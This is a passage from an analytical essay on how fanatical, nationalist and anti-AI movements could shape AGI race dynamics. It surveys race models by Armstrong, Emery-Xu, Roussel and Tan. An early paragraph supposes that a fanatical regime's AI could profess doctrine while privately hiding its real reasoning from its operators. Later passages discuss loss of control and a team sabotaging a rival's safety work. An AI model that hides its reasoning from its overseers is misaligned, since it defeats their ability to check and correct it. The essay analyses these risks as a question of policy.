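Althaus and co-authors fear fanatics but expect them to lose, partly because liberal democracies produce about 75 per cent of world output and NATO is the strongest military alliance. Fanatics also make poor allies. Communists regard religion as superstition, fundamentalists regard communists as godless, nationalists from different countries fight one another, and all of them tend to see moderates as weak or corrupt. Democracies can stay allied while disagreeing about a great deal. Regimes with very different doctrines do sometimes cooperate, as Hitler and Stalin did under their pact and as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea do now.

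The epistemic penalty affects strategy as well as science. ISIS wasted resources holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of the final battle. The penalty could grow as AI improves. A fanatical government would want systems that agree with its doctrine, and rivals who trained theirs to seek the truth might pull ahead. But the fanatics' AI might learn to profess the doctrine while privately reasoning from evidence, as Althaus and co-authors think successful ideologues have often done. That would keep the fanatics competitive, but they would have trained a system to hide its reasoning from its operators, which is much of what people worried about loss of control fear.

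Closed societies also lose talent. Many skilled people have left Russia since 2022, and more than 70 per cent of Chinese students who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States stay there. The Chinese figure is better evidence that a richer and freer country attracts talent than that fanaticism drives it away, because the essay doesn't class China's government as fanatical. A regime can also stop skilled people from leaving by closing its borders, as North Korea does and Nazi Germany did during the war.

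Fanatics' disadvantages take time to compound, as Althaus and co-authors acknowledge. Their prospects therefore get worse the longer AGI takes, but the disadvantages matter little if fanatics build it first. The Soviet Union remained a superpower for decades despite a very inefficient economy, partly because it exempted military work from doctrine. A movement that captured the United States or China would inherit working laboratories, chips and skilled researchers, and might need them to remain effective for only a few more years to build AGI.

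Regimes can also steal AI models they couldn't develop themselves. If they copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, they get a trained model without having to do the research behind it. Poor regimes can also sometimes get the weapons they want. North Korea probably spends about a quarter of its economic output on its military and nuclear programme while many of its people go hungry.

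Even if fanatics do lose, their movements don't necessarily lower the risk. The Taliban's failure to build AGI doesn't make the world safer, since Afghanistan would not have built it under any government. A movement lowers the risk only if it takes over a country that would otherwise have built dangerous AI and slows that work down. The argument also assumes that slower development is safer. That would be true if researchers elsewhere used the extra years to learn how to control AI, or if the remaining competitors stopped hurrying, but not if a purge that delayed the work also removed the people most likely to report a fault. Evidence against the argument would include a case in which ideological control slowed a dangerous technology but accidents became more common anyway, or in which a regime caught up through espionage before its mistakes had set it back much. Soviet genetics under Trofim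 Lysenko and physics under the Nazis are obvious places to start looking.

### A public that refuses

In 2021 the writer Erik Hoel called for a "Butlerian Jihad" against AI, a name from the novel *Dune*, in which humanity revolts against thinking machines. Hoel wanted to ban AI research by treating it like the creation of human-animal hybrids, according to *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*, a reply that opposes the ban. Most societies would forbid such hybrids without weighing their benefits, which is how moral opposition differs from ordinary regulation.

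The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described how this kind of opposition might work in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). Miller expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to stir up fears that two centuries of fiction, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, have given the public. AI research would then become shameful, he argued. Researchers with other well-paid options would leave, investors would stay away, and lawyers, banks and cloud providers would refuse to work with AI companies, because moral disgust spreads to anyone who deals with the offender. New laws would be easier to pass and to enforce, since people report what they think is evil. Miller thought stigma could slow AI more than a formal moratorium. In the discussion under the essay, he hoped for enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades without anyone getting hurt.

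Others want to build such a movement on purpose. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 forum post, argues that companies will block any rule worth having until a grassroots movement changes what is politically possible. It draws this conclusion from the failure of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models disclose their safety plans, submit to yearly audits and protect whistleblowers. The leading AI companies opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One veto is thin support for so broad a conclusion, but it does show that a modest rule designed by experts can fail without public support.

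In *AI is not inevitable*, David Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable, proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Krueger thinks the barriers are "political, not technical". In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) wants campaigners to learn from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, whose demand was simple enough for anyone to judge and applied to both superpowers.

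Many people already seem to oppose AI with the conviction such a movement needs. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* examined attitudes to AI art, AI companions, legal AI and chatbots. Most opponents of each use except chatbots disregarded its possible risks and benefits. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' measure of moralisation used AI 42 per cent less, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of the research, *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026).

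Opposition like this resembles a sacred value, so companies can't buy it off, and it might succeed where expert advice fails. But for the same reason, it is poorly suited to reducing any particular danger. The researchers found that one general moral attitude explained people's views of all four uses better than separate worries about each. People with that attitude might campaign hardest against the AI they meet every day, such as picture generators, and hardly notice a military laboratory. They would also have little reason to stop if AI became safe.

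The argument also assumes that the restraint binds everyone building AI. Most of its advocates see this and ask for a treaty. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by popular online video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* describes the fear of losing a race as the only argument for speed that deserves respect, and therefore argues for a joint commitment by the United States and China. Miller thinks global regulation is probably impossible without global stigma. That would be difficult in China, where public anger would affect the laboratories only if the Communist Party allowed it to.

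A movement confined to one country could still help if that country sets the pace. The forum post mentions the view that the United States, not China, is the main obstacle to ending the race, and that an American slowdown might ease the pressure on everyone. But if China kept going at full speed, it would need only months to take the lead. A reader of *AI is not inevitable* adds that rules that hold back the weaker developers first and leave the stronger ones free to race would do more harm than good.

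Stigma might not restrain all AI developers equally, even within one country. Miller observes that scientific fields under constant moral attack end up with unusually stubborn and disagreeable people, because the others leave. If that happened in AI, the researchers who cared most about public opinion would leave first, and those who stayed might also care less about safety. The premise would fail if chips, money and researchers moved abroad after one country imposed limits, or if its rivals' progress didn't slow. It could also be weakened if staff records showed that the people who resigned under public pressure had been the cautious ones.

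### One project under state command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a state-led project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the leading American laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through defence contracts instead of outright nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would work at a secure site under constant monitoring. He argues that competing companies might all rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety.

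Secrecy matters to this argument because a careful developer achieves little if a careless one can copy its work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

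This argument concerns mass movements only indirectly. Forcing rival companies together takes more political will than most governments have in peacetime. Aschenbrenner expects fear to create that will, as it did in March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks and Congress spent trillions of dollars. Nationalism or war could do the same, and wartime governments have taken command of science before.

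Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why a merger that speeds up American AI might still make it safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several American companies are on course to reach human-level AI four months before China, and that the safety work needed to go further takes six months. If they stop to do that work, China overtakes them. If a single project with all their computing power reaches human-level AI eight months ahead of China, it can stop for six months and still be ahead.

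Forethought expects that merging the American laboratories would probably prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal the weights, which could shrink the lead again. Bureaucracy might also slow a single project, which would lose the pressure that makes competing companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research. Above all, a government that had merged its laboratories to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, however large its lead. The nationalism that made the merger possible would also make a pause look like surrender, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes nationalism will make AI safer.

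Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development in a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it concentrates power. When several companies develop AI, each has rivals with the skill and motive to notice if someone there has secretly built a system to obey one person. A single project has no such rivals, and it has less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else becomes weaker by comparison. A government could write checks and balances into the project but drop them later, whereas a company that faces competitors has to keep selling to survive.

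Aschenbrenner thinks private companies pose a greater danger of a coup than governments do, because chief executives might control superintelligence with hardly any checks. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, and that nobody would try to make nuclear weapons safer by giving several companies their own arsenals. This argument is persuasive for a healthy democracy, but much less so for a state controlled by a movement that has already weakened its courts and purged its officers.

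People disagree partly because they estimate the dangers differently. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and says that if the danger of AI takeover were much greater, it could outweigh its worries about concentrated power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* mostly warns about concentrated power, but it acknowledges that scattered development makes high safety standards harder to maintain. An international project would at least divide control among governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one, though a nationalist government would probably be among the last to sign it.

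Some opponents reject state control altogether. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that government ownership would damage innovation, competition and free speech. It also cites reports that Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares in them or a portion of their profits. Owning shares wouldn't by itself let the government stop a training run.

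The case for centralisation also assumes that the state wants safety. In May 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* used the name of the wartime atomic bomb programme for an effort to make AI safe. Eighteen months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project but "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025) thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and preferred the Apollo programme, but they also regarded American leadership in AGI as vital.

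Some people want the state to take over AI for other reasons. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that public laboratories cooperate, limit the resources they spend on training and stop pursuing AGI. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls on the American left to seize the companies without compensation, arguing that their owners hold a "weapon of mass destruction". A government that came to power on such demands might well slow AI down, whereas one elected to defeat China would have promised voters to speed it up.

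The project's rules and budget would be early evidence of which kind it was. Its safety staff would need the authority to delay a training run, and outsiders would need a way to find out if someone overruled the staff. A harder test would be a situation Aschenbrenner imagines, in which safety measurements look ambiguous, a three-month delay might clear them up, and intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He is not confident that a government would handle this well, and argues only that startups would handle it worse.

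## The case that movements change little

Many scholars of international relations would say it matters very little whether the officials in Aschenbrenner's scenario are liberals, nationalists or communists. No world government can protect a state from its rivals, so every government has to worry about what a stronger rival might do to it. If a technology seems likely to bring dominance, they will all feel pressure to get it first. On this structural view, a movement that captures a country during an AI race takes over a race that would have happened anyway. The argument also has an economic version, in which companies compete for profit whoever is in power.

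The history of nuclear weapons gives the structural view some support. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Mao's China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built them, under governments with widely different ideologies. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969 despite their shared doctrine, and three years later Mao welcomed President Nixon because both men wanted a counterweight to Moscow. But Japan and West Germany could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. American protection explains much of that choice, but people in both countries had also turned against militarism after 1945.

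### A race without ideology

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the structural argument into one line:

U = m − ψm′

Here U is a country's security, m is the capability of its own AI, m′ is the capability of its rival's, and ψ is how much the rival's capability counts against that security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ψ is 1 and both countries start at 100. In a year, each can add 20 by racing or 10 by working carefully. If both race or both take care, they stay level and each scores zero. If only one takes care, it scores −10 and its rival scores 10. The formula has no term for doctrine, and each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up level, with AI that neither took enough time to make safe.

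But the formula also leaves out the harm a country would suffer if its own AI went wrong, so under it a country would race even if ψ were zero and the country had nothing to fear from anyone. Some race models count that harm and weigh it against enmity, and enmity may depend on what a government believes.

*Against racing to AGI* uses a similar game to describe how advocates of racing see the world, and then revises the payoffs. The numbers are one side's payoffs, and only their order matters.

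| One side's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the revision | 3 | 1 |

The paper lowers the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because haste could cause catastrophes. It lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the leader might never achieve dominance. Rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or catch up, since following is easier than leading.

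Even after these changes, racing never scores worse than holding back. The case for holding back therefore depends on another claim in the paper, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent likely to race if the country races, but only 30 per cent likely if it holds back. If we treat the scores as real quantities for illustration, racing scores 1.2 on average and holding back scores 2.1. But if the rival is 80 per cent likely to race even when the country holds back, holding back scores only 0.6 on average and racing is better.

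Unlike in the advocates' version, where racing is better whatever the rival does, a government's choice in the revised version depends on what it expects the rival to do. A movement could change that expectation on either side.

### Three risks of an AI race

Rendall and colleagues give the most recent statement of the security dilemma as it applies to AI. They argue that a race would expose states to the risks of being overtaken, war and loss of control. The risk of being overtaken does not depend on ideology, since at most one country can win and the one that starts the race may not be the winner.

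Most of what they say about war also concerns states' strategic positions rather than beliefs. They think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. They also consider whether a state would attack a rival to stop it from getting superintelligence first. They have doubts, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and partly because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

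A race would make loss of control more likely by leaving less time and fewer researchers to work out how to align AI. Secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks and for rival countries to cooperate on safety. The least cautious developer could also decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AGI, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. All of this could happen even if the governments involved had no grand ideas about society.

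One example from Rendall and colleagues fits the structural view less well. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". People who said that feared Soviet power, but they also thought life under communism would be worse than death, which is a judgement about doctrine. The Cold War also provides evidence for the structural view. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it had no interest in its enemy losing control of them. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing AI safety research for the same reason.

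In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China was not yet determined to race to superintelligence. They noted that it was not publicly talking or acting as if it were, and that neither China nor the United States had imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also been inconsistent. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that national security experts criticized the decision. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions.

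This is a problem for the structural view that rivalry and a promising technology are enough to start a race. If they were, Beijing should be racing. A defender of that view could answer that China has too few advanced chips to try, that it is racing in secret, or that its leaders don't expect superintelligence to bring dominance and would race if they did. The last answer is plausible, but it makes the race depend on a belief about technology, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. A few hundred officials and engineers could hold that belief without a mass movement behind them.

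### Companies and the China argument

AI companies have reasons to hurry even if governments don't. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that commercial competition already leads AI developers to cut corners on safety. On the economic version of the argument, talk of national rivalry mostly helps these companies get money and avoid regulation.

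In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors follow the argument about China from 2017 onwards through congressional testimony, advertisements, policy submissions and lobbying campaigns, and ask what the people making it stood to gain. One of the four set out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

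AI companies and their investors have often warned about China when they wanted government money or looser rules. In 2017, the New Yorker reported, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Scale AI and Palantir warned about China while they sought military work. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. When California was considering SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training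 data.

Mark Zuckerberg's position changed with Facebook's interests. In 2016 he jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Two years later, when Facebook faced the Senate over a privacy scandal, his prepared notes said that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese competitors, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. Altman made a gentler argument at the Senate hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* analyses. He used the story of small business to link American values with lightly regulated AI. The study finds this hard to reconcile with an industry whose largest companies buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders.

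Companies use the China argument to support opposite policies, which is the best evidence that the argument follows their interests. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports so that the United States can stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Still, these examples show what companies said and gained, not what the government would have done without them. Corporate profit alone doesn't easily explain the Biden administration's export controls, since they cost American chipmakers sales. Transformer reports that people around that administration believed AGI was coming soon and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Some of them came from research groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) In Brookings' *Are the US and China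 really in an AI race*, a speaker agrees that some people in both countries treat the race as the purpose of their work, but doubts that competition drives most American policy.

Transformer also offers evidence that China has priorities other than building AGI. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

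But if the race is largely a story that companies tell for profit, beliefs still seem to matter, because the story works only if listeners find it convincing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. That works only because the listeners already fear China, and a nationalist movement would presumably make them fear it more.

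Talking about an AI race could also help start one. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that when governments treat AGI as a contest for survival, they create the secrecy and distrust that seem to prove them right. Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. That is one person's remark, but it shows how a slogan meant for American voters could weaken the case for caution in Beijing.

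### Who counts as a threat

Constructivists, a school of international relations scholars, object more generally that states respond to their beliefs about one another as well as to one another's power. Alexander Wendt gave the best-known example in the 1990s, when he wrote that Americans worry less about five hundred British nuclear weapons than about five North Korean ones. The British weapons could destroy American cities, but hardly any Americans expect Britain to use them that way.

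A change of doctrine can also turn a friend into an enemy quickly. At the start of 1979, Iran was an American ally whose air force flew American F-14 fighters. By the end of the year, after the revolution, supporters of its new government were holding American diplomats hostage, and the F-14s belonged to an enemy. A change of doctrine can reduce hostility too. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same, even though it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Structural scholars answer that a failing economy forced Gorbachev to retreat. The economy surely contributed, but it had been stagnating since the 1970s, and Soviet leaders had kept arming.

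Beliefs about AI could have similar effects. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government might attack because it fears a rival's AI can disarm it, even if no AI can. A structural theorist can accept this and say that any government might make the same mistake. A constructivist can reply that a government is more likely to make it about a country it already regards as evil.

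A fair test of the structural view would compare rivals that are equally powerful and differ only in doctrine, and history seldom provides one. It is hard to imagine senators demanding deregulation to beat Britain if it, rather than China, were a few months behind the United States in AI. But Britain is also much weaker than the United States and depends on it for protection, so the comparison doesn't isolate doctrine. Around 1900, Britain faced two rising powers, and it settled its disputes with the United States but built battleships against Germany. Britain and America shared a language and a broadly liberal form of government, but distance could also explain the difference, because Germany was just across the North Sea and America was an ocean away.

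The closest precedent for AI may be the American dispute with Japan over computer chips in the 1980s. Japan was a democracy and an ally, yet the Reagan administration feared losing the chip industry to Japan and imposed tariffs in 1987. Shared values did not prevent a commercial fight, which supports the economic version of the argument. But the two countries never came close to an arms race, and Americans did not conclude that they had to accept a serious risk of disaster to stay ahead. A constructivist would attribute this to shared values, and a structural theorist to the American troops stationed in Japan. If China became a democracy but kept the same army and AI laboratories, the structural theorist would expect Washington to go on restricting China's access to chips, while the constructivist would expect many of the restrictions to end.

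## Does nationalism make rivals hostile, and does hostility make them careless?

A constructivist who fears nationalism in an AI race assumes that nationalism makes rival states more hostile to each other and that hostile rivals take less care over the AI they build. Either assumption could be false. Nationalists might turn on minorities at home instead of foreigners, and a government that hates its rival might still test its systems thoroughly, since a disaster would hurt its own people too. Researchers have tested the first assumption with data on wars, revolutions and football, and have studied the second mostly with formal models. The second is the better place to start, because hostility that had no effect on safety work could make war more likely but would not make AI harder to control.

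### A race between teams that dislike each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, extended by many later ones, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

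A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ determines how much skipping precautions helps a team win. If μ is 10, teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, and a team that drops every precaution gains only one point. If μ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat any careful one.

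The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each win it takes from a rival is worth the difference, se. It therefore gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

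se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

disaster risk = 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and 0 otherwise

With two teams and a μ of 0.5, the risk is zero at an enmity of 0.25, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 75 per cent at 1. Both teams would be better off if they could agree to be careful. At an enmity of 1, each would expect a payoff of 0.5 if both took full precautions, but only 0.125 in the race. Neither can fix this by being careful alone, because the main effect would be to make the other team more likely to win.

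According to the formula, nationalism that makes rivals more hostile adds the most risk when enmity is low. Raising enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 50 percentage points of risk, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 25. Enmity doesn't matter if cutting corners brings little advantage. With two teams and a μ of 2 or more, the risk is zero at any enmity up to 1.

The number of teams and their enmity also affect the risk only through their product, en. This matters for the argument that a nationalist government could make AI safer by merging its laboratories. Suppose four companies with an enmity of 0.25 become two national projects with an enmity of 0.5. The product is still 1, so the risk stays at 50 per cent. The merger lowers the risk only if the nationalism behind it less than doubles the enmity. This is a rough guide, because the model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards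 every other, while American companies presumably resent one another less than they fear a Chinese victory.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams and a μ of 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
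|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises with enmity in every column, but the size of the effect varies widely. When each team knows only its own capability, quadrupling the enmity adds just ten points to the risk, because the risk is already so high. Teams that know they are weak cut corners on safety, and with such a low μ every team is fairly weak. Even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only 0.4 when enmity is 0.25. So in a secretive race where taking risks helps a team win, a nationalist movement might add little to an already severe danger.

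The model leaves out enmity above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. A fanatic who thinks the enemy is absolutely evil, and that any means of stopping him is justified, could well prefer ruin for everyone to the enemy's permanent victory. Putting an enmity of 2 into the formula gives a risk of about 88 per cent, but the formula doesn't account for how differently such a team would behave when it was losing. A losing team with an enmity below 1 still hopes that the winner has been careful, but a fanatical team hopes for the disaster. It therefore has a reason to sabotage the winner's safety work or launch an unfinished system of its own, and the model allows neither.

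### Luck, boasting and the country behind

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, then:

P(state 1 wins) = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5 and more than 99 per cent if m is 50. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it takes care. As m grows, it becomes willing to take a large risk for a small lead.

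Emery-Xu and colleagues found that greater enmity either lowers the level of safety states choose or leaves it unchanged, whatever the states know about each other. They also found that even fairly low enmity can bring the danger close to its maximum if the race is very decisive, or if failed tests by the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster.

They point out that enmity can arise because states are already rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would be terrible. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter enemies are unlikely to take many risks to build a slightly better fighter jet. A nationalist movement can increase the rivalry, but AI that promised lasting dominance could produce high enmity even between countries with no previous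 quarrel. This part of the model fits the structural view fairly well.

Nationalism might also affect what states believe about each other's progress. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Soviet leaders wanted to convince the Americans that the United States was too far behind to compete, but they never proved the claim. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the Americans built quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 and set off no race, although neither superpower wanted it to have them. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. Still, nationalist leaders have an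 extra motive for boasting about AI, because their own public enjoys it, and a rival may believe them.

The type of regime could matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies are more averse to disaster than autocracies, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. If so, a democracy racing against an autocracy lowers its own safety level because its rival is reckless. A movement that turned one of the leading countries into a dictatorship could also make laboratories in the other country less careful.

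Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, consider how hostility affects the country that is behind. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety and gambles on the technology. In that case, catching up lowers the risk to both sides, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

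China is a few months behind the United States in AI, which looks more like the close case than the distant one. On this model, American export controls that keep China just behind would be a reasonable precaution if the two countries were moderately hostile, but dangerous if they were bitter enemies. Stafford and co-authors also warn that safety research can partly offset its own benefits, because making the riskiest technology somewhat safer may persuade states that have been holding back to use it.

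### Hating the rival and fearing AI

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, losing the race can be as bad as a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a disaster can be much worse than losing. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which the paper bases on surveys of experts. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if anyone loses control. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1 and depends partly on hostility and partly on how quickly AI can be turned into military power. C, the harm from losing control, has no upper limit.

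If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P − 1

In this formula, s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and P is the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. If the states are evenly matched and σ is 0.1, the condition is roughly C ≥ 2.6W − 1.

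Suppose both governments put C at 1.2. If W is 0.7, a joint pause is worthwhile as long as C is at least 0.8, so a pause can hold. Now suppose a wave of nationalism in both countries raises W to 1. The threshold for C rises to 1.6, and both states race, although nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous AI is. If a different movement then convinced both governments that losing control would be worse than they had thought, raising C to 2, a pause would become possible again.

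A mutual pause would be possible but not certain, because each state would still prefer to race if it expected the other to. To pause even against a racing rival, a state needs a C of about 5.9 when W is 0.7, and 8.9 when W is 1. Between the lower and upper thresholds, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Nationalism could therefore make a pause less likely both by raising the thresholds and by making each side expect the other to race.

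Hostility also matters more in the country that is behind. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and W is 1. The leader will join a pause once C passes about 0.04, because it would probably win anyway, but the laggard will not join until C reaches 3.1. Lowering the laggard's W to 0.7 would reduce its threshold to 1.9, whereas the same change in the leader's W would hardly matter. The paper gives both states the same W, but each state's threshold depends only on its own payoffs. Like Stafford's model, this suggests that a surge of nationalism in China would currently hurt the prospects for a pause more than an equal surge in the United States.

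This model also leaves out the fanatic who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Since W cannot exceed 1, a rival's victory is always worth at least 0, and a disaster is never worth more than 0. The paper also treats each country as a single decision-maker with one estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues point to worried experts, opinion polls and government summits as signs that C is rising, but a population can be frightened of AI while its government is not. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

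*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's rival is about to deploy AI with a 15 per cent chance of destroying everyone, and that deploying first would carry the same risk. The country faces that risk whatever it does, and can only affect who gets the prize if things go well. If the disaster were a thousand times worse, both options would be worse by the same amount, so the country would have no more reason to wait. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

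The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses might still win, and its AI would then be safe. In Tan's, the race is already under way, and the rival will continue even if the other state pauses. Tan argues that enough fear could produce cooperation in an earlier model because the states in it had not yet started racing. If Tan is right, a movement that fears AI would need to succeed early or in both countries at once. Tan proposes making developers liable for disasters and sharing the winner's prize. Sharing would make losing less bad, which in effect lowers W. Nationalists would probably be the hardest to persuade to share.

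Tan's rivals cannot count on each other to stop, but a shared danger can restrain competitors who can respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, they keep to the pace of safety research, because each would lose its future profits in a disaster. At intermediate levels of danger, they might do either.

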